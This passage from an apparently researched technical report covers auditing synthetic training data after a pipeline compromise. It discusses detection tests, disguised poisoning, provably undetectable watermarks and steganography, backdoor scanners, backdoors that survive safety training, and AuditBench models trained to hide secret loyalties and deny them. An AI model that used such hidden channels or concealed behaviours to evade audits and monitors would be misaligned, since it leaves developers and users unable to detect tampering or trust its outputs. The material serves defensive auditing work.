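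MMD has another drawback for checking a training dataset. The kernel used by Gao and colleagues compares only answers to the same prompt, but a pipeline may have stored just one answer to each. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one answer per prompt. A clean copy of the teacher generates 100 new answers to the prompt, and the tester ranks the suspect answer among them by how predictable its wording is to the teacher. An answer that came from the teacher is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the ranks from many prompts cluster at one end, the suspect answers were not generated the way the clean copy generates them.

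Zhu and colleagues found that the test worked well against hidden instructions to ignore a model's safety rules. Its power was between 86% and 90%, averaged over every share of affected answers from 0 to 100%. It could barely detect light compression. The test requires a teacher the team can run itself. Checking the whole window would take 2.5 million new answers, which would cost $7,500 at the prices assumed for replay.

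*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs the teacher's parameters but no new answers for the prompts under suspicion. It calculates how surprising each token is to the teacher, subtracts the surprise the teacher would expect at that point, and adds up the results. Dividing by the typical variation gives each answer a score:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

Here *s* is the surprise of a token, *H* is its expected value and σ² is its variance, and the sums are over all tokens in the answer. The method adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers with scores above 3. An attacker who adjusted the temperature to make the average look normal could therefore still leave too many answers with scores above 3.

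Counting extreme answers works better than averaging when only a few answers have changed. If one clean answer in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the window would contain about 25 such answers. If a fifth of the 250 altered answers exceeded it too, the count would rise to about 75, an increase of ten standard errors. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) estimates that the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε when individual answers reveal the substitute. For MMD, it grows with 1/ε². The paper's own method for detecting partial substitution can't check a stored dataset, because it asks a live service for random numbers and looks for biases in the replies.

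In *API-TAIL*'s main tests, a cheaper model supplied 5% or 10% of 200 answers. The teacher was Qwen3.8-27B in the first two rows below and Gemma-4-31B in the other two. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had up to 400.

| Teacher and answers | Power at 5% | Power at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 9% | 33% |
| Qwen, long | 19% | 69% |
| Gemma, short | 29% | 89% |
| Gemma, long | 95% | 100% |

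These results also depended on where the substitute ran. For long Qwen answers, the substitute in the table was an older Qwen model run by an outside provider. When the same model ran on its developer's own platform, the power at 10% was zero, even with 400 answers. A published detection rate therefore may not apply to a team's own pipeline.

None of these experiments went as low as the 1% in the worked example, and in most of them a different model wrote the whole answer. An attacker who edits one sentence changes much less. The tests are therefore better at detecting that a gateway switched models than at finding a few careful edits.

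### Innocent causes of a difference

A small *p*-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the cause may be a change in the prompts rather than tampering. Suppose 20% of answers to hard questions recommend the library, compared with 5% of answers to easy ones. If a third of the questions are hard, the overall rate is 10%. If 39% of the questions sent during the six hours were hard, the rate for that period would be 10.9% even without tampering.

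The team can deal with this by comparing hard questions inside the window with hard questions outside it, and doing the same for each topic and style. Comparing answers to identical prompts is better still, but it requires generating new answers on clean software. With one new answer per prompt, the library signal would fall from 4.7 to about 3.4 standard errors, because the reference would be no larger than the window. Generating several new answers per prompt would recover most of the loss.

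A provider may also update the teacher without telling anyone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 low-cost model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public log entry in which the provider recorded redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. If changes came at a steady rate, such a service would have about a 7% chance of changing during a ten-day generation run. Temporary faults can look like tampering too. Chauvin and colleagues cite problems at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

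Timing helps separate these causes. Tampering by the gateway should stop when the team removes the malicious package, whereas an update to the teacher would normally remain. The team can also monitor the teacher directly. Chauvin and colleagues use prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can change which one it produces. They estimate that hourly checks cost about $0.52 a year per service. A team could send these prompts both through its gateway and straight to the provider. A change on both routes would suggest an update to the teacher, while a change only on the gateway's route would suggest a problem with the gateway. However, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* warns that a dishonest intermediary may recognise test prompts and treat them differently.

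Making a test more sensitive doesn't help it rule out innocent causes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can detect a single step of additional training from the probability of one token. A test that sensitive would react to a harmless update as readily as to an attack.

Formatting can also cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged it every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the model about 21% of the time. A new parser version could cause the same false alarm in a training dataset.

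*API-TAIL* measured how much detection suffers when a test allows for differences between legitimate configurations. It set its thresholds using 16 to 19 such configurations of each model, with different temperatures, default instructions and repetition penalties. With thresholds set the same way, its versions of the MMD and rank tests detected none of the cases in which a cheaper model supplied 10% of 200 short answers. A team checking its own data is in a better position than an outside auditor because it knows its settings and has clean samples made with them.

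It can also use those samples to check the standard error. The ten-day run in the worked example contains 39 other six-hour periods. If the library's rate typically varies by 0.5 points from one clean period to the next, instead of the 0.19 that the formula predicts, a rise of 0.9 points is not remarkable.

### Looking for individual odd samples

A two-sample test can show that a group has changed, but the team may also want to know which samples to remove. Older methods for finding them look for samples that stand out:

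- A perplexity filter measures how surprising a language model finds each text. It catches gibberish and strange trigger words, but not fluent text.
- Activation clustering (2018) sorts samples into groups by their internal representations in a model, and treats an unusual group as suspect.
- Spectral signatures (2018) finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the samples furthest along it.

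Statistical tests such as activation clustering and spectral signatures suit attacks that insert a strange token or a false label, because the altered samples share a conspicuous feature. They did poorly against *Phantom Transfer*, whose poisoned answers look ordinary. Draganov and colleagues converted each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used these two tests and two similar ones to remove suspect samples. They then trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the rest. The model named Ronald Reagan in 64% to 82% of its answers about favourite figures, compared with 78% when they had removed samples at random.

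That experiment was especially hard for these methods because they look for a suspicious minority, and every sample was poisoned. In the worked example, 99% of the window is clean, so the methods would at least have a clean majority for comparison. The word-frequency filter in the same study did not need one, because it compared the poisoned data with a clean reference. It still flagged only 4.1% to 5.4% of poisoned samples, compared with 3.6% of clean ones, whereas it caught every sample containing the trigger word from an older attack.

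Review by a language model is the newest of these approaches, and its success depends on what the model is told about the attack. Draganov and colleagues tested a language-model judge on an earlier attack's dataset about Israeli dishes. The judge was told what to look for and caught every poisoned sample, while the word-frequency filter caught none. Against *Phantom Transfer*, a judge given no information about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples.

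False alarms also matter when altered samples are rare. At its false alarm rate of 7.8%, the uninformed judge would flag about 1,930 clean samples in the window. Even if it caught all 250 altered samples, they would make up only about 11% of the samples it flagged.

A classifier that is poor at picking out individual poisoned samples can still help detect poison across a group of samples. Draganov and colleagues trained one on real examples of the poison to sort samples into five classes, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and filtering with it stopped only one of the four attacks. But over 1,000 samples, that ten-point difference is nearly eight standard errors. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing whole datasets as well as single samples. Auditing the whole dataset would help much less in the worked example, where a ten-point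 difference in 1% of the samples would move the average by only 0.1 points. A real team would also lack examples of the attacker's poison to train on.

Banerjee and Aarne list three open problems in auditing training data. The first is detecting poison that an attacker has disguised, as in *Phantom Transfer* or subliminal learning. They know of no technique that works for this. The second is finding the samples responsible for a known bad behaviour, which they consider more tractable because there may be relatively few behaviours bad enough to worry about. The third is building filters that work on trillions of tokens without discarding too much good data.

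A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents would still let 250 through if an attacker planted 250,000, which is only 0.00029% of the text used to train a model with 5 trillion parameters. Fewer would get through after a brief compromise. An attacker who controls a gateway for six hours can alter at most 25,000 stored samples, of which about 25 would survive such a filter. However, nobody has demonstrated a filter anywhere near that accurate against disguised poison.

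### Text that no test can distinguish

Better tests can't detect every change, because some changes are undetectable in principle. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved this in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) for watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let someone recognise a model's text. The MMD test of Gao and colleagues could detect an ordinary watermark because that kind makes certain tokens more likely. An undetectable watermark changes only the source of the random choices, so the probabilities stay the same.

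Suppose the teacher is equally likely to write "paid" or "settled". Normally, a random number determines which word it writes. With an undetectable watermark, a calculation based on a secret key and the surrounding text determines the word. Anyone with the key can check whether the choices follow the calculation. To anyone else, the choices look random, and each word still appears half the time.

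Steganography, the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking content, can work the same way. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn showed how to choose among normal texts so that the choices encode a message. Without the key, no test that a computer could finish in a reasonable time can distinguish the result from text that contains no message.

Both guarantees depend on assumptions that an attacker inside a gateway may not be able to meet:

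- The calculation must be secure, in the sense that nobody can tell its output from random numbers without the key. Most modern encryption depends on similar assumptions, so this one is fairly safe.
- The text must leave enough room for choice. If the teacher runs at temperature zero, or only one short SQL query is correct, there may be nothing to choose between.
- The attacker must choose from the teacher's real distribution of answers. A gateway could request several answers to each prompt, but the extra calls would appear on the provider's bill. A rough imitation of the teacher would leave differences for a test to find.
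- The key must stay secret. Investigators who found it in the malicious package could run the test themselves. Cryptographers have designed versions in which the sender holds only a public key, which would avoid this weakness.

The guarantees also cover only tests on the text. If the team fixed the teacher's random seeds in advance, rerunning the teacher with those seeds could still expose the attacker's choices.

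Training a student on the data and measuring its behaviour is itself an efficient test. So if no efficient test can distinguish the altered dataset from a clean one, students trained on the two must behave the same on any questions the team could write without the key. Perfectly hidden text could therefore identify a dataset or carry stolen information, but it could not make the student generally more biased or less capable.

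The argument does not rule out a student that misbehaves only when its input contains something derived from the secret key, since the team could not write such an input to test it. Such an attack seems very difficult, because the student would have to learn this rule from data in which the pattern looks random to anyone without the key, and the key isn't available during training either.

*Phantom Transfer* does not have this kind of protection. The hidden instruction changes the probabilities of the teacher's answers, and the student's new preference proves that a test could detect the change. The team could train a model on the data and ask it about Reagan. The attack succeeds because the team doesn't know which question to ask, and a rare trigger phrase works for the same reason.

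## What should be done with suspect data and with models trained on it?

A team can search its logs, replay samples and run statistical tests, and still not know whether anyone altered its data. It then has to decide what to do with the suspect samples. In the worked example, there are 25,000 of them, and the main choices are:

| Choice | Cost in the worked example | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
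| Keep the samples | Nothing at first | All of it |
| Keep them after checks | About $1 for 300 replays, plus staff time | Alterations that are too few or too well hidden for the checks |
| Regenerate them | About $230 | Altered samples that the team never put in the suspect set |
| Discard everything downstream | Regeneration, plus retraining every model that used the samples | Copies and derived data that the team failed to trace |

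The prices are the same as for replay, but regenerating the samples costs more than replaying them because the team has to generate about 78,000 candidates to end up with 25,000 samples.

The team could also delete the samples without replacing them. It would lose only 2.5% of the dataset, which may not matter unless those six hours produced most of the samples on one subject.

### Comparing cost with expected harm

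Let *C* be the cost of regeneration and *H* the harm that would follow if the team used altered data. Let *p* be the probability that the current samples are altered, and *p*′ the probability that the replacements would be. Regeneration is worth its cost if:

*C* < (*p* − *p*′) × *H*

If the team regenerates the data on clean software, *p*′ is close to zero, so under the rule it compares the cost of regenerating with the probability of alteration times the harm.

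After the log review described earlier, the probability of alteration was 2.1%. At that probability, spending $230 to regenerate the data is worthwhile if altered data would cause more than about $11,000 of harm, and a publicly released model with a backdoor could easily cause that much. A team that has not yet trained on the data should therefore usually regenerate them. It should still replay some of the old samples first, because finding an alteration would show that the attacker was changing data and make every other dataset that passed through the gateway much more suspect.

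The decision is harder when regeneration is expensive or a model has already trained on the data. Regenerating the synthetic text behind Arcee's Trinity model would cost at least $24 million, so at a probability of 2.1%, the harm would have to exceed $1.1 billion to justify it. For a smaller team that had to spend $2 million on retraining, the threshold would be about $95 million.

The rule doesn't give a clear answer when the plausible harm ranges from well below the threshold to well above it. A model that drafts product descriptions might do little damage even with a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne imagine the other extreme, a poisoned coding agent that writes most new software for nine months before its developer notices the poisoning. Companies and the government then have to rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. A team that doesn't know which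 of these its model will resemble could justify either decision by picking a convenient value for *H*.

Limiting the harm may be easier than estimating it. For example, the team could keep the model out of security-sensitive work until they retrain it. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. A company that could not survive the larger loss should be more cautious than the rule suggests.

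### Combining several checks

Clean replays can further lower the probability that a team's data was altered. In the log-review example, 970 of 1,000 teams found nothing, and 20 of those had altered data. Suppose each of the 970 now replays 300 of the 25,000 samples in its exposure window. If 250 of the 25,000 are altered, a team has about a 4.9% chance of missing them all, so about 19 of the 20 teams with altered data would find an alteration. Of the 951 teams that still found nothing, about one would have altered data, so the probability falls from 2.1% to about 0.1%.

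This figure applies only if the attacker altered at least 250 samples in ways that replay can reveal. With 50 altered samples, 11 of the 20 teams would miss them all, and the probability would fall only to about 1.1%. Suppose instead that four of the 20 teams had data altered in ways that replay can't reveal, such as a biased choice among genuine answers. Those four would get clean results however many samples they replayed, so the probability could not fall below about 0.4%.

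The calculation also assumes that an alteration missing from the logs is no harder to find by replay than any other. This would be false if the team replayed prompts from the gateway's own log, because an instruction the gateway had added and logged would escape both checks. In the worst case, all 20 teams would have this kind of alteration, and 300 clean replays would leave the probability at 2.1%.

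A team can estimate this overlap on a test copy of its pipeline, at least for the kinds of alteration it thinks to try. Suppose it makes 100 different alterations, and two checks miss ten each. If the checks were independent, about one alteration would get past both. If eight get past both, the team should use 8% as the combined miss rate, not the 1% it would get by multiplying the two miss rates.

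### Two older precedents

Software projects have faced the same choice between verifying and rebuilding. In August 2011, the administrators of kernel.org, the main distribution site for the Linux kernel's source code, discovered intruders on several servers. According to the site's notice, excerpted in Linux Today's *Security breach on kernel.org*, the intruders gained full control of one server, changed its remote-login software and added malicious code that ran at startup.

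The project's notice, *Security breach on kernel.org* (2011), stated that the administrators believed the source code was unaffected and were still verifying this. They had good reason to be confident because Git, which stores the code, computes a hash for each of the kernel's nearly 40,000 files. The hash that identifies each version depends on those file hashes and on the whole history before it. Several thousand developers and other users held copies, and their computers would have detected a mismatch at the next update if an intruder had changed an old file on the server.

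The Linux Foundation's *The cracking of kernel.org* told users not to worry about the source code, but conceded that the integrity of the servers "was lost". The administrators had to rebuild them. Corbet's *Kernel.org's road to recovery* (2011) reports that the site returned on 3 October with only three of its many code collections. To restore the others, developers first had to check their own machines and create new signing keys.

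The ready-made archives of kernel releases were a separate problem. In a reader comment on *kernel.org compromised*, rickmoen (2011) reported being told that the intruder could have altered an archive and signed it on the same server. The signature would then have been worthless, but anyone could make a new archive from the verified source history.

The exposure window turned out to be much longer than it had seemed. Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2024) describes a report by the security company ESET, which found that the malware had infected four of the servers, two of them possibly for up to two years. Checks based on the outside copies did not depend on the length of the window, provided the copies predated any tampering.

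The FreeBSD project, which develops another operating system, had an intrusion in 2012 that affected files it could not verify. FreeBSD (2012) reported that an intruder used a developer's leaked login key to reach two machines that built third-party software packages. The project found the intrusion on 11 November and believed it might have begun on 19 September.

FreeBSD compared its source code with a clean copy held elsewhere, and its existing packages with hashes of known good copies. Everything matched, so it kept both. But it had no outside copy of the packages it had built for its next release, version 9.1. It deleted and rebuilt that whole set, although it had found no evidence of tampering. It also published the hashes of the deleted packages so that users could check whether they had downloaded any.

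FreeBSD wrote that it could not guarantee the integrity of copies available during the exposure window, even for packages it had verified, presumably because an intruder could have replaced a file for a few weeks and then restored it. FreeBSD recommended that users consider reinstalling affected machines from scratch.

Because of this decision, FreeBSD released version 9.1 late and with only a small set of packages. It did not finish restoring its package-building service until April 2013, more than five months after it discovered the intrusion.

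A data team can treat its samples the same way. In the worked example, it can keep the 975,000 samples with matching, well-protected hashes, as kernel.org kept its source history. The 25,000 that passed through the malicious gateway are like the FreeBSD 9.1 packages. The team can rebuild these samples from verified seeds and templates, as FreeBSD could rebuild its packages from source code it had verified.

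### Comparing models trained with and without the suspect samples

If a student model has already trained on the suspect samples, the team can train a second model without them and compare the two. Both should train on the rest of the dataset, because clean data can make a hidden trigger work. Even two clean training runs will differ slightly, so the team needs several models of each kind to recognise an unusual difference.

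Ordinary test scores may not reveal a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 models trained with backdoors with matching models trained on clean data. The average score on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' scores. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. They fell in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models trained to be negative about a subject.

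Hughes and colleagues suggest that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can expose tampering, but a team would need a matched clean model to know that the score was abnormal. In most of the experiments, they poisoned 10% of the training examples, 400 times the share in the worked example, so a smaller attack might not change the score noticeably.

The second model is also useful as a reference for judging individual texts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A reviewer could easily have dismissed that text, but it stood out when the researchers compared how the suspect model and a reference model processed each text.

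### Tracing behaviour back to samples

Once a team has seen a suspicious behaviour, it can look for the samples that caused it. The most direct test is to remove a group of samples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Influence methods estimate the result without retraining, but they also need a known behaviour.

A model may instead reproduce the altered samples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave 12 backdoored models only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. They collected 6,120 outputs and compared them with the training data. The training examples that most often had a close match among the outputs all contained the trigger. A team that has its training data could run the same comparison and check whether the closest matches are in the suspect set.

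This works only if the model has memorised the altered samples. In the Harry Potter experiment, a simpler way of collecting outputs produced almost nothing about the backdoor, so a team that finds no suspicious matches has learned little.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

A scanner looks for a trigger without knowing what it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built theirs on this memorisation. It has four steps:

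1. Collect text from the model, using 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the text.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary questions and measure its effect. A trigger tends to make the model's answers more predictable, and the model pays less attention to the question.
4. Test the ten strongest candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

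The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

The detection rate of 88% for the first group would be misleading in a calculation like the ones above. All 41 models had the same trigger and fixed sentence, so the rate measures how well the scanner finds one attack in several models. The five models the scanner missed also scored close to zero, so lowering the threshold would not have caught them. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested fixed triggers, and that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context.

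Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler search for teams that already know which behaviour they are looking for. They tried about 24,000 tokens as possible triggers and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three methods that construct triggers mathematically never recovered the real one.

The researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates, which a team investigating an unknown attack could not do. A two-token trigger would be much harder to find, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. In one model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour, so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the trigger.

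Other scanners examine a model's parameters without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it. In those cases the attacker controlled how the model was trained, which someone who had compromised only a gateway normally would not.

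Results on small models may not carry over to large ones. From 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on finding and removing backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that scanning parameters works best on small models and that large language models remain an unsolved problem. They also found that clean models can develop weaknesses similar to backdoors by learning accidental patterns in their data. A scan result, whether positive or clean, therefore does not prove whether anyone tampered with the training data.

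### Auditing behaviour

A hidden preference may have no trigger to find, so an auditor has to question the model and look for unusual behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent can do this. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or too much deference to users. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

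The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text, the figure rose to 58.0%.

Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool raised the success rate to 86.6% for one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, which are closer to what most generation pipelines produce. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

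The study does not show how often the agent would wrongly accuse a clean model. Every model it examined had a hidden behaviour, and the agent had to make ten guesses each time. A team could measure this by including some models trained without the suspect samples, without telling the agent which ones they were.

Running two different audits can reveal more than running either one twice, because each can catch problems the other misses. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent transcripts from Petri, a tool that holds long test conversations with a model. The agent did slightly worse overall with these transcripts, but it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it relied on ordinary chat. It detected a hidden concern for animal welfare more often with ordinary chat, in 60 of 64 runs compared with 37 with Petri.

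### Further training or retraining

A team that finds a backdoor may try to train it away, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 examples of correct behaviour greatly weakened a simple trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one of them, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect.

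Removing a known trigger may also leave others that work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a search for triggers in backdoored models. Most of those it found were garbled strings with little connection to the trigger the attacker had planted. On average, their success rate was less than 5% lower than the original trigger's. A team that trained its model to ignore only the original trigger could therefore mistake a partial repair for a complete one.

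Pruning, which removes part of a model's network, has a similar problem. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components, one backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models kept only about 75% of their score on a general knowledge test. After the researchers pruned 90%, the success rate of another backdoor, which made models respond negatively, rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be certain that the model is clean.

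Retraining from an earlier checkpoint is more reliable. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters, and one saved before the model trained on any suspect samples cannot contain anything learned from them. The team should check its hash, because an attacker with access to storage could have changed the checkpoint too.

The team will usually have to repeat the whole training stage that used the suspect data. Training programs shuffle their samples, so the 25,000 suspect samples would be spread throughout the run. If each batch contained 256 samples, the first batch would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one suspect sample. But a team that used the dataset only for fine-tuning can restart from the model as it was before fine-tuning, which usually costs far less than training from scratch.

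The training software also has to be clean. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reset all of an image model's parameters and retrained it on clean data. An ordinary backdoor then worked less than 2% of the time, but one built into the network's structure still worked 96.2% of the time, because retraining changes only the parameters. Altered samples can't create a structural backdoor, but a malicious package on the training machine might, so the team should compare the code that defines the model with a trusted copy.

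If retraining is too expensive, the team can keep the model and monitor it. Banerjee and Aarne call this AI control, which means watching a model's actions during use and blocking harmful ones without assuming the model is trustworthy. It suits a coding agent whose changes other software can inspect before anyone uses them. It is weaker against a slight political bias, because each answer may look too harmless to block.

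### What to ask a data supplier

After a compromise, a customer that buys data should ask its supplier for:

- **The software that ran.** The supplier should identify the malicious version and say when each affected program loaded it and stopped running it.
- **A list of suspect samples.** The customer needs identifiers or hashes for the samples it received, so that it can find the models that trained on them.
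- **The reach of any stolen credentials.** The supplier should say whether a thief could have changed stored data, and when it replaced the credentials.
- **Independent evidence.** If the supplier says that hashes match, it should explain when it made them, where it kept them and who could have changed them.
- **The checks it made.** The customer needs to know how many samples the supplier checked, how often the method misses an alteration and what the supplier could not check.
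- **The hashes of any withdrawn files.** FreeBSD published these in 2012, and a data supplier can do the same without publishing the data.

A supplier that does not want to reveal its prompts or its other customers could use an independent verifier, as described earlier, or give each customer only the records for that customer's data.

In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma argues that a supplier's statement should not be a company's only evidence. The company also has to record what the incident meant for its own systems. For training data, this means listing the models trained on the suspect samples, the checks the company made, and its reasons for keeping or retraining each model.

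Sharma writes about deployers, the EU AI Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. He cautions that a supply-chain compromise is not automatically a serious incident under the Act. His advice applies only by analogy to a company that buys data to train a model. The guidance from the NSA and its partners addresses data suppliers but is not legally binding. A customer that wants a list of suspect samples after a compromise should therefore have a contract that requires the supplier to provide one by a set deadline and to keep its records for a minimum period.
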